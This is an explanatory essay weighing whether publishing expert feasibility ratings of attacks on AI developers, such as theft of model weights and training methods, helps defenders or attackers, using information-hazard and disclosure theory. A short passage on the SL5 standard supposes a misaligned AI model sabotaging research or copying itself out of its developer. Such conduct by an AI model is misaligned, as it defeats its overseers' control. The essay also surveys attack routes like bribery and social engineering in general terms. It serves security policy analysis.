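# Publishing feasibility ratings of attacks on AI developers: help to defenders or guide for attackers?

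## What is a table of attack routes by attacker, and why might it be hazardous?

A feasibility table for attacks is a planning tool in computer security. Each row is a route an attacker might take, each column is a class of attacker, and the number in each cell is an estimate of how likely that attacker is to succeed by that route. Researchers have drawn up such tables for attempts to steal a copy of an artificial intelligence (AI) company's most capable model. Both the company's defenders and potential thieves can read a published table.

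### What a thief would take

A trained AI model, such as those behind today's chatbots, is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using huge amounts of data, and they determine nearly everything the model can do. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor its use or enforce usage rules.

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model, which is far higher than the cost of using it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4 and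 Gemini Ultra, but these figures still illustrate the gap. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from them.

Developers have other secrets worth stealing, such as their training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report on such secrets (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen method helps only a group with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen file of weights can be used immediately. The victim also cannot get the file back. According to Nevo and colleagues, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly by 2024.

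Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. The file runs to terabytes, so a company can watch for large outgoing transfers, and few employees need to read the whole file. The architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it. None of this applies to models whose weights the developer has released to the public.

### Thirty-eight routes and five attackers

The best-known feasibility table for weight theft is the "Capability Assessment" that RAND (2024) printed in the same study. Its 38 rows are attack vectors, each a distinct route by which an attacker can get closer to stealing the weights. They fall into nine categories:

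- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- AI-specific attacks
- gaining unusual access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which covers methods such as bribery and extortion

Twelve of the table's 38 rows are physical intrusions or human intelligence methods rather than hacking techniques. One row is "armed break-in" and another is "military takeover".

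The columns are five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which Nevo and colleagues define by what an attacking operation has to spend.

| Class | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
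| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

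The classes describe individual operations rather than the organisations behind them. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 while it runs low-effort attacks on many targets, and a state can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Besides larger budgets, operations in the top two classes can draw on the powers of a state, including legal cover and the interception of communications. OC3 is an awkward class because it combines crime syndicates with insiders, such as a senior researcher with a grudge, who have little money and no team but already have access to sensitive systems. Nevo and colleagues group the two together because robust defence against either costs about the same.

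Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can likely thwart OC3 operations. The standard for SL5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. The ratings helped the RAND team decide which defences belong at which level, and people now use the levels to assess real companies. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. That is enough to keep out cybercrime syndicates, but not skilled hackers working for a government.

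Each cell in the table gives a feasibility rating from 1 to 5. A 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, a 3 means 40 to 60 percent, a 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Three rows show how much the ratings can vary.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
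| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Social engineering means manipulating employees into doing something that lets the attacker in. Even an amateur has about a 50% chance of success with it, and attackers at OC3 and above are expected to succeed. Bribery is very unlikely to work for a lone operator but likely to work for a syndicate with a million dollars. Only states have a realistic chance at candidate placement, which means getting one's own agent hired by the target. It is one of nine rows that score 1 in all of the first three columns (the report's text counts eight).

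The 190 ratings in the grid rise steeply from the amateur column to the OC5 column. Amateurs are rated 1 on 28 of the 38 routes and never higher than 3, whereas OC5 attackers are rated 5 on 20 routes and never 1.

### What one number assumes

The ratings are based on the judgment of 32 experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed, including government security personnel, industry specialists and staff of the leading AI developers. The experts gave estimates, objected to draft ratings and argued with one another in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the rows. Each published rating is roughly the centre of the experts' opinions, not an arithmetic mean. When an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had demonstrably carried it out, the researchers set the claim aside.

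They also told the experts exactly what to estimate, and readers need these definitions to interpret the table correctly. Each rating describes a single operation. Suppose one operation has a 10 percent chance of succeeding by some route, which is rated 1, and an attacker makes ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A low rating is therefore little reassurance against a state that can mount a hundred operations a year.

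The ratings are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 defences, roughly the protection that comes with modern commercial software and cloud services. If a route consists of beating one particular defence, such as hardened hardware, the rating assumes that the company has that defence. A developer near SL3 is a harder target, so if the Financial Times account is right, many of the ratings overstate an attacker's chances against OpenAI or Anthropic, by an amount the table doesn't show.

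Each rating also refers to the member of the class best able to carry out that attack. For example, the 4 for bribery at OC3 applies to a criminal group that is good at bribery, not to the typical disgruntled employee, who is also in OC3.

An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker needs several further attacks to get them. A software flaw that only lets an intruder run code on a random company laptop, with no useful permissions, does not count. So a 5 does not mean an 80 percent chance of theft, because a theft may take several successful attacks. If it takes three steps, and each has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have worked, the whole chain succeeds about 34 percent of the time. Even so, Nevo and colleagues warn that weakness to a single vector can in most cases compromise an organisation's security.

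The estimate covers whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the cost and the risk. Military takeover gets only a 2 at OC5, probably because the strongest states have enough soldiers but would be unwilling to use them this way. The ratings are therefore partly forecasts of what attackers will choose to do, and a publication that changed those choices would change what the experts were estimating.

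RAND reports that the experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks but differed widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They also agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state classes, so the columns for the most dangerous attackers are the least certain.

The ratings are also ageing. Seven rows, including all five AI-specific ones, have an asterisk to mark attacks whose nature could change very rapidly. One is model distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. It scored 1-1-2-2-3 in 2024, so no attacker short of a top-priority state operation was rated as having better than a 40 percent chance of success. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies warned that six AI firms based in China had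 used distillation on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The warning does not refute the rating, because extracting capabilities is different from copying weights and campaigns by commercial firms are hard to place in an OC class, but it is a good reason not to rely on that row today.

### How true information can do harm

The worry is that such a table poses an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosophical survey of the ways knowledge can cause harm, defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A badly wrong rating is therefore not an information hazard, though it may mislead both attackers and defenders. The experts disagreed so much about states that it is unclear how much hazardous information the OC4 and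 OC5 columns contain.

Bostrom sorts these hazards by their effect and by how the information travels. A ratings table would be an "enemy hazard" in its effect, meaning that an adversary grows stronger by learning something. He lists six ways the information can travel, and four are relevant to such a table.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The equivalent in model weight security would be a list of the unrepaired flaws in a named developer's servers. RAND's table contains no such data because its ratings are for attacks on an imaginary average company.

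An idea hazard is a general idea that can do harm even without details, because a capable person can work out the rest. The idea of using fission to make a bomb was hazardous before anyone had a design. Similarly, a criminal group that had only considered hacking a developer might read the row "vendors with access to information" and start thinking about the developer's suppliers. It is unclear how often this would happen. Nevo and colleagues expect most security experts to find most of the vectors familiar, but say that some senior experts do not know of certain offensive tools or presume them infeasible.

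The numbers themselves pose an attention hazard, meaning that the ideas are already public and the harm comes from showing an adversary which ones deserve effort. Bostrom observes that there are countless ways to do damage, so an adversary has to search for the best ones, and anyone who points them out does part of that search. For example, if a country's public debate dwells on defence against viral attack, a hostile group may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives. In RAND's table, a crime syndicate can look down the OC3 column and find a 4 for bribing an employee and a 1 for planting one. Both ideas are old, and the table adds only the comparison. The case is hard because a security team with a limited budget would want the same comparison. Bostrom notes that the better defenders are at focusing on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions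 may be to an adversary.

Last, a template hazard occurs when someone presents a pattern that others can copy. Bostrom's examples include a firm's way of organising itself, which a rival imitates, and a bad role model. A table of numerical ratings offers little to copy. The closest thing to a template in the RAND report is the collection of hundreds of real attacks that accompanies the list of vectors. A group might model its own operation on one of these.

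Concealing an idea is also risky, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He also says explicitly that his paper catalogues the harms of information without weighing them against the benefits. Calling RAND's table an information hazard therefore means that it could help a thief, not that RAND was wrong to print it.

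### Expected theft, with and without the table

The natural way to compare the benefit and harm of publication is by the expected number of thefts in a year. For each of the five classes of attacker, let N be the number of operations against AI developers in a year, and let p be the chance that one such operation ends with stolen weights. The expected number of thefts is the sum of N × p over the five classes. Here p is the chance of a completed theft from a real developer with its actual defences, whereas the rating in RAND's table concerns one step of an attack on an average company.

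Publication can raise p by helping attackers choose better routes, or lower it by helping defenders close those routes. It can raise N by persuading more people that theft is worth trying, or lower it if the low ratings put them off. In an invented example, attackers run 20 operations a year, each with a 5 percent chance of success, so one theft is expected. If publication helps defenders more than attackers and cuts the chance to 4 percent, expected thefts fall to 0.8. But if it also tempts attackers into six extra operations, expected thefts rise to 26 × 0.04, or 1.04, and the table has done slight net harm even though each operation is less likely to succeed.

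Publishing the table must be compared with RAND keeping it back. Attackers would still have had their own experience and everything else in print, so only what the table adds to what they already knew or could easily find counts against publication. Defenders would still have had their own experts, and RAND could have briefed them in private. The question is therefore whether publishing the table lowers or raises expected theft compared with not publishing it.

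## What have AI security reports published, and what have they held back?

AI security reports have differed in how much they publish. RAND published all 190 of its ratings in 2024. A second RAND team collected a similar set for its 2026 report on algorithmic secrets, but the report leaves out the numbers. A third group, also in 2026, wrote a security standard that focuses only on the strongest attackers.

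### How RAND made the 2024 ratings

More than half of the 32 experts RAND interviewed worked or had worked at leading AI companies, the likely victims of the attacks. Eight were senior security staff, six were other senior staff and four were former employees. The rest were six government security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The acknowledgements name 18 experts and thank others who did not want to be named, but RAND doesn't connect any name with any rating.

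The study's lead author said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, that the team lacked much of the information it needed. The work took more than a year. The experts came from several countries and included people who work on cyberattacks and people who defend against them. The report cites several hundred written sources.

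RAND encouraged the experts who reviewed its draft ratings to concentrate on the ones they thought were wrong. This was a sensible use of their limited time, but an expert who didn't comment on a rating may have agreed with it or had no opinion.

Each rating is only a rough centre of opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. A single whole number also doesn't show how far apart the opinions were. If five experts say 1 and five say 5, the centre is 3, the same as if all ten had said 3. Experts were split nearly that widely over state attackers. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that some believed standard industry practice would stop even the most capable state operations, while others believed that nothing physically possible would stop them. Nevo thinks the evidence clearly rules out the first view and that the second is somewhat overstated, since states are known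 to have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

RAND reports in words that the experts disagreed about two vectors. One is side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical by-products of computing such as noise or power use. The other is direct access to a large stock of software flaws that nobody has reported. RAND doesn't publish the range of opinion for each cell or the number of experts behind it. It may have had no clear figures to publish, since so much of the feedback was in words. Still, a security team deciding how far to trust a rating of 3 would want to know how many experts had reviewed it.

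The experts also could not check their estimates against a record of thefts from AI companies. Nevo knew of two leaks of capable models, Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked, and an employee of one of Mistral's customers put the Mistral model online. We can learn little from either case about an attacker who has to get past serious defences. The evidence behind the ratings comes mostly from attacks on other kinds of organisation.

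### Rows that rest on testimony

RAND included an attack vector in its table on one of three grounds. For most vectors, the researchers found evidence that the attack had succeeded against a real digital system. Some AI-specific attacks were too new for such evidence, and RAND included them if most of the experts who commented thought them likely. In a few cases, involving advanced methods used by some states, the evidence was not public, and RAND relied on testimony from more than one expert that real uses had occurred.

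Because of the testimony rule, the list of rows discloses information even without the ratings. Readers can learn from a row admitted under this rule that several people in a position to know believe someone has carried out the attack and kept it secret. They could not have learned that from news reports or academic papers, because the rule applies only when those sources contain no evidence of the attack.

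RAND's list of vectors does not mark which ones these are. However, where the researchers had no direct evidence of a real attack, they gave similar or analogous examples. A patient reader of the appendix could look for vectors that are not specific to AI and are supported only by such examples. There can't be many, since RAND describes the cases without direct evidence as "few".

This confirmation is more likely to help a second-tier state than a leading one that already uses the method. The leading state learns only that outsiders know about the method, which might prompt it to change its habits. The second-tier state may have wondered whether the method works in practice and is worth the money to develop, and learning that others have succeeded removes some of that doubt. But RAND does not say who used the method, against whom or how, so a state trying to develop it would still have most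 of the work to do. The confirmation is also valuable to a company's security team, which has no other way to learn that an attack it considered fanciful has happened.

The testimony is also hard to check. RAND could use public cases to overrule an expert who called an attack infeasible, but it had no comparable way to refute an expert who said an attack had happened in secret. This could push the ratings for states too high. Requiring more than one witness helps, though people who work in the same agencies may have heard the same story.

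RAND worries that its ratings are too low. Many of its national security experts said that the public never hears of the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they know about, so counting only detected operations would underestimate what states can do. Candidate placement, which is rated 5 in the OC5 column, is a good example. When Rodriguez asked how common it was, Nevo replied that it was really hard to say because both sides prefer not to talk about such cases. Nevo gave the example of Kim Philby, whom Soviet intelligence recruited as a student in Cambridge before he rose through British intelligence. The rating must therefore rest far more on expert judgment than on public cases.

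### What the 2024 study leaves out

In its chapters on method and attack vectors, RAND attributes several omissions to limits in scope or knowledge rather than to the danger of publishing. It leaves out attacks that are unlikely to be part of a theft, such as corrupting a model's training data. It rates each vector separately, without assessing how well an attacker could combine them. It also assumes that some attackers, particularly states, know of vectors that security experts don't.

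Nevo's example of such a gap is differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking encryption that became public in the late 1980s. IBM later revealed that it had known about the method since the mid-1970s. By IBM's account, the US National Security Agency had known even earlier and apparently persuaded IBM to keep it secret. A panel of outside experts in 1980 would have left the method out of its table, and defenders who relied on the table would have had no warning of it.

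Another gap is the threat from a company's own government. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign country trying to copy the weights unnoticed. RAND does warn that companies will find it significantly harder to protect themselves in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

The most important omission for the safety of publication is that the table does not rate attacks on any real company. Fourteen of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies and presumably knew a good deal about their employers' weak points, but RAND asked everyone to rate attacks on an average technology company with basic defences. RAND said it did this so that all the experts would answer the same question, but the choice also kept information about specific targets out of the ratings. RAND accepts that AI companies have security information they cannot "effectively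 or responsibly" share with outsiders, and it expects them to adjust the ratings privately to their own circumstances.

Otherwise the study discloses a lot. Its appendices include the interview protocol and real examples of the attacks, and RAND had already released an interim version in 2023. Nevo described the report as an attempt to cram what the team had gathered into about 150 pages. RAND argues for publishing because one company's security decisions can affect the wider public, so policymakers need enough shared understanding to discuss them with the company. RAND does not weigh this benefit against the possible help to attackers in those chapters, even though it says in them that some attack tools are more accessible than many security experts realise.

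### The missing scores of 2026

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same scheme to what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They list and describe 44 attack vectors, often with real examples. They set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and the defences each requires. They also asked experts to rate how feasible each vector was for each of the five classes of attacker, which should have produced 220 scores.

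Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write, "Full scoring results appear in Appendix D," but Appendix D is about compartmentalization, the practice of dividing up secrets so that few people know all of them. The scores are not in the other four appendices either, and the list of tables has no entry for them. The report does not explain why they are missing, and the summary published on RAND's website on 20 July 2026 does not mention them, so readers cannot tell whether RAND decided to withhold the scores or lost them in production.

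The promise of confidentiality to the experts doesn't explain the gap. Twenty people took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and the researchers interviewed eight experts individually. The workshop followed Chatham House rules, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The researchers anonymized individual answers and said they would present aggregated results. A table of 220 aggregated scores would have kept that promise, as the 2024 table did.

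The report also gives two different accounts of how the experts rated the attacks. According to the chapter on attack vectors, they used a scale from 1 to 5, as in 2024. According to the chapter on methods, they gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to a five-point scale. A 5 in the 2024 table means that the attack has a better than 80 percent chance of success. A 5 built from yes-or-no answers would more naturally mean that nearly all the experts thought the attack feasible, and they could all think that even if it works only one time in three. Without a table or a conversion rule, readers can't tell which kind of rating the findings are based on.

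The researchers also did not publish their "gap scores", which compared how capable the experts thought attackers were with how strong they thought the defences were. These scores showed where a security level was too weak or stricter than it needed to be, and the team used them to adjust the final levels. A thief would probably prefer a list of such gaps to the feasibility ratings, because an attack that is feasible against an unprepared company can be hopeless against a prepared one. If the adjustments worked, though, the published levels should already close the worst gaps for companies that adopt them.

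### What the text gives away

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still describe the main results of the scoring in prose. The experts judged several vectors feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. These include exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering, former employees and compromised software suppliers. Most of them succeed because defenders are careless. Software supply chain attacks scored highly for all five classes, whereas tampering with hardware in the supply chain was much harder for OC1 and OC2. Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as their top concern.

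The RAND report publishes the highest scores and withholds most of the others. This is odd if the aim was to deny attackers guidance, since an attacker would look for the highest scores first. The missing scores matter more to defenders, who also need the low ones to decide what to leave for later. However, much of what the report publishes is already familiar. For example, most criminals already know that people leave passwords lying around.

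The prose is also much vaguer than a table. In their summary, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5, but the 2024 table gave bribery a 1 for both OC1 and OC2. Perhaps the experts thought an amateur could more easily bribe someone for a research idea than for a huge file of weights. Or perhaps they were thinking mainly of employees who talk too freely at conferences, which an attacker needs almost no resources to exploit. A table that rated each method separately would have shown which explanation was right.

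A reader could probably fill in only some of the blanks from the 2024 table. The researchers count 38 of their 44 vectors as inherited from the earlier study, but only about 30 appear by name in both lists. Seduction and front companies, for instance, have no row of their own in 2024, and the 2024 rows for password cracking and model distillation are missing from the new list. Even where the names match, the old rating may not carry over. For example, listening in on one conversation rarely gets a thief a file of several terabytes, but it may be enough to steal an idea.

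The recommended defences are a better source of clues about the ratings. In the 2024 study, RAND matched security levels to classes of attacker and placed a defence against a particular vector at the lowest level whose attackers were rated above 1 for that vector. Social engineering is rated 3 for amateurs, so defences against it begin at SL1. Bribery first rises above 1 at OC3 and candidate placement at OC4, so defences against them begin at SL3 and SL4 respectively. A reader who knows this rule can use the defences to infer something about the ratings. If a defence first appears at SL3, the experts probably thought that OC3 was the first class with a realistic chance.

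The 2026 report follows the same general procedure, so readers should be able to infer some of its unpublished scores from its defences. Blocking the view through windows first appears at ISL3, and monitoring for unusual radio emissions first appears at ISL4. A reader might guess that the experts thought a crime syndicate could watch a whiteboard from outside, but that only states could use radio methods. That guess could be wrong, because the team also considered cost, the value of layered defences, and the experts' general advice.

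Even a correct guess would recover only part of a row. RAND defines each class as having all the capacities of the ones below it, so scores should never fall from left to right. If the first score above 1 is in the OC3 column, there are still 20 possible sequences for the last three scores, from 2, 2, 2 to 5, 5, 5. The defences show roughly who can attempt an attack, but not how likely they are to succeed. Publishing graded defences therefore reveals an approximate version of the ratings, even if the report leaves out the table.

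### A standard for the strongest attackers

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the security level that RAND had described most tentatively. It describes the attackers in almost the same words RAND uses for its OC5 class, without naming a country, and keeps RAND's cautious aim of a system that could "plausibly" stop them.

A standard written for OC5 attackers doesn't need to compare all five classes, because defences against OC5 are supposed to stop the less capable ones as well. Its users don't have to know, for example, whether a criminal syndicate would do better with bribery or a stolen laptop. The standard can therefore leave out much of the comparison that makes RAND's table an attention hazard, though a state could still use a detailed list of defences to learn what to expect.

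The SL5 standard is more specific about what needs protecting than RAND's 2024 study, which deals only with the theft or copying of weights. Its threat model covers the most capable models, the research and software that could help an adversary build similar ones, the inputs someone could use to corrupt a model, and the outputs someone could use to imitate it. It covers sabotage and loss of access as well as theft. It also treats AI models as possible insider threats, since a misaligned or compromised model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company. RAND did not design any of its five classes with such a model in mind.

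The standard applies to "covered models", those that pass capability thresholds each company sets for itself. Outsiders can learn from the threat model what kinds of asset a developer should guard most closely, but not which of its models the developer counts as covered.

A task force of about 50 people from AI companies, chip makers, data centre operators and government is behind the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it wants American AI developers to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The plan includes mapping how a developer could be attacked and identifying the gap between today's best security and SL5. That gap analysis could be more sensitive than anything in RAND's table, since it would concern the defences that leading companies actually have. The project's main outputs are a draft standard,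 a roadmap, a list of obstacles and how to deal with them, and prototypes of new defences. It also plans joint papers on barriers and solutions, but the Institute does not say how much of the gap analysis they will include.

However, the institute has published its broad conclusion that current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach SL5 and that, without a change of course, they will probably not get there before AI can automate AI research. This would hardly surprise a foreign intelligence service, and it reveals no weakness the service could use. Publishing it helps the institute explain to companies and governments why they should pay for better security.

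### Different readers, different detail

How much detail each report includes depends partly on its intended readers. RAND wrote its 2024 study for company security teams and the policymakers who have to talk to them, and the ratings give both groups the common scale they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote the 2026 report for a similar audience but put more effort into describing what protection would involve at each level, including a worked example at an invented company called FrontierOrg. Readers can follow most of this advice without seeing the scores, but they cannot check whether the scores support it. Thiergart and colleagues wrote for people building data centres, who need requirements they can implement more than a comparison of attackers such as burglars and spies.

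None of the three was written to describe the weaknesses of a named company. They discuss RAND's average firm, the fictional FrontierOrg and the unnamed owner of "covered models". The Financial Times story did name companies, putting OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Under RAND's rule, defences needed only against routes rated 1 for all of the first three classes do not begin until SL4. Someone who reads both the story and RAND's published table can therefore infer that the two companies may lack some of those defences, which neither source reveals on its own.

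## When does disclosure help defenders more than attackers?

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity. The opposite slogan, from the Second World War, is "loose lips sink ships". Each is right about some kinds of secret, so whether RAND should have published its ratings depends partly on which kind they are.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The experts' distrust of secrecy goes back to *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 work on military codes by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. It lists six requirements for a good cipher. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Kerckhoffs used "system" to mean the tables, codebooks and machines that an army gives its officers. The key, a short secret that the users agree on and can change at will, stays hidden. He reasoned that if many people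 hold a secret codebook, the enemy may capture one in any engagement. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

Petitcolas (2023) argues in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that any secret is a point at which a system can break, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

This is advice about how to build systems. An AI developer that follows it assumes that thieves already know how its security works, and makes sure they would fail anyway. But a developer whose defences are still inadequate may lose a lot if someone publishes the gaps. It isn't safe to make an unrepaired weakness public, and the company can't fix one as quickly as it can replace a key. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, points out that secrecy increases an attacker's work, and that a flaw does no damage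 until someone who might exploit it finds out about it.

Kerckhoffs himself published weaknesses in his own country's ciphers. He wrote that French professors were recommending systems whose key a fairly experienced codebreaker would find in under an hour. He didn't think it made him a bad citizen to expose weaknesses that foreign enemies could easily exploit. However, the war ministry was reportedly already thinking of replacing its codebook, and an army can change its cipher much faster than a company can rebuild a data centre.

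The security expert Bruce Schneier (2004) goes further in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, arguing that keeping information about vulnerabilities secret certainly doesn't help. He was responding to the US Department of Homeland Security, which wanted regulators to keep reports of telephone network failures secret in case they gave terrorists a "virtual road map". A ratings table might raise much the same worry. Schneier answers that attackers already know to target the most connected parts of a network, and that software companies didn't bother to fix flaws until outsiders routinely published them. He concedes that secrecy keeps "dumb" terrorists, who might not find the weak points on their own, in the dark. This concession matters more than he suggests, because an attacker who is poor at finding weak points can still be dangerous once someone has pointed them out.

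### Swire's model

In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration, tried to work out when each slogan is right. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a synopsis of his article, he sorted cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
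|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The case for disclosure is strongest for open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and improve, and weakest for the location of a minefield. RAND's ratings could fall into either of the other two categories, public domain or information sharing. If attackers and defenders both already know roughly what the ratings are, they are in the public domain, and publishing them makes little difference. If both would learn a lot from the ratings, publishing them is information sharing, and it could help either side more.

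How much disclosure helps attackers depends on whether hiding the information would have worked. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the theory, illustrates this with a pit covered by leaves. The pit may well catch a trespasser who comes down the path once, but one who comes every night will soon learn to walk round it. A hidden defence is therefore unlikely to keep working against a large number of attacks, and the US military was reporting more than 10,000 a month on its computers at the time.

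The value of secrecy also depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt. An attacker who sees a companion fall into a hidden pit learns where it is, but a burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without noticing it. Swire therefore thinks surveillance is worth keeping secret even against repeated attacks.

The last factor is whether attackers talk to one another. If the first trespasser can warn the others, their attacks are no longer like first attacks. Mass-market software is an extreme case, because hackers all over the world can attack their own copies at no risk and post the results online. Swire combines the three factors into one principle, that secrecy works better the more each attack resembles a first attack. When critics on the Full Disclosure mailing list objected to the 2004 article, he defended it by arguing that computer security often differs from physical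 security in these three respects.

By this standard, keeping ratings secret would be more useful for some attacks in RAND's table than for others. A criminal group can try exposed credentials against many companies, see at once which attempts work, and read about other people's results, so it would learn little from a high rating. An armed break-in is expensive and a failed one may end in prison, so few groups have any experience of it. Attackers would learn more from a rating for this attack, but the rating might be wrong, because physical attacks are among those RAND's experts disagreed about most.

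Secrecy would offer the least protection against the strongest states. They rarely mount top-priority operations, but RAND notes that they build reusable tools and infrastructure, which make each further attack much cheaper than the first. Their intelligence agencies also know which methods have worked before.

Thieves after a valuable secret may share less than hobbyists do. *A Strategic Analysis of Information Sharing Among Cyber Hackers* uses game theory to model two hackers attacking one firm. It assumes that each wants to receive information but gives the other a competitive advantage by sharing it. Two gangs competing to sell the same stolen model would be in a similar position, and a published table would give both of them information that neither would have shared. Network security experts also told Swire that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Both points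 suggest that secrecy may work better for attacks on AI developers than it does for mass-market software.

AI, however, is making it less useful to hide the ratings for digital attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI had so far mainly sped up existing methods of cyberattack or increased their scale, rather than creating new ones. Attackers who can make more attempts can also learn more quickly which ones work, without seeing the ratings.

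According to Cybersecurity Wiki, disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many outside users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and no chain of command can make them act. An army, by contrast, can brief its officers in private and order them to fix the problem. The leading AI developers fall in between because they are few enough for RAND to brief each security team privately, but RAND can't order any of them to act. The argument for publishing is therefore stronger if developers need outside pressure than if they only need information.

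### What each side knows and can use

Swire's model is hard to apply precisely. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls it only "semi-mathematical", because it rates the factors high or low without using numbers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, don't use numbers either, but they analyze how disclosure helps attackers and defenders in much more detail. They wrote after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, its 2019 text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their arguments from computer security.

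Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what each side would have known without the publication, which they call counterfactual possession. Attackers might have discovered the same thing themselves or heard it from other attackers. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it. Feasibility ratings would do little for amateurs who can't act on them or states that don't need them, but could help some attackers in between.

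Most security experts already know most of RAND's attack vectors, so listing them does little harm and little good. Defenders probably have more to learn than attackers from the ratings, because they are worse placed to know how often attacks work. An attacker knows whether an operation succeeded, but the victim may not, and RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. This favours publishing the ratings.

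Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than what difference their own paper makes. They therefore reject the excuse that someone else would have published something similar anyway. RAND's table of mostly familiar routes may add little to what thieves know, but the effect could be much larger if every security institute published finer ratings each year. Judged this way, publication looks somewhat riskier than when we consider RAND's table alone.

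The next factor is the ability to use the knowledge. Anyone can read a grid of numbers from 1 to 5, so the table is easier to absorb than most research. But a gang that learns from it that bribery is feasible still has to find a suitable employee, the money and a way to get the file out. A security team also needs more than the table, but RAND supplied much of what it needs in the same report by matching defences to each class of attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend this kind of extra effort to make a release favour defence. The table therefore favours defenders on this factor, but only because RAND published it alongside those defences.

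Some kinds of knowledge are also easier than others for the opposing side to use. A centrifuge design for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbour build a better bunker. Thieves and security teams want the same comparison of attacks from feasibility ratings, so this consideration favours neither side.

### Whether a defence exists

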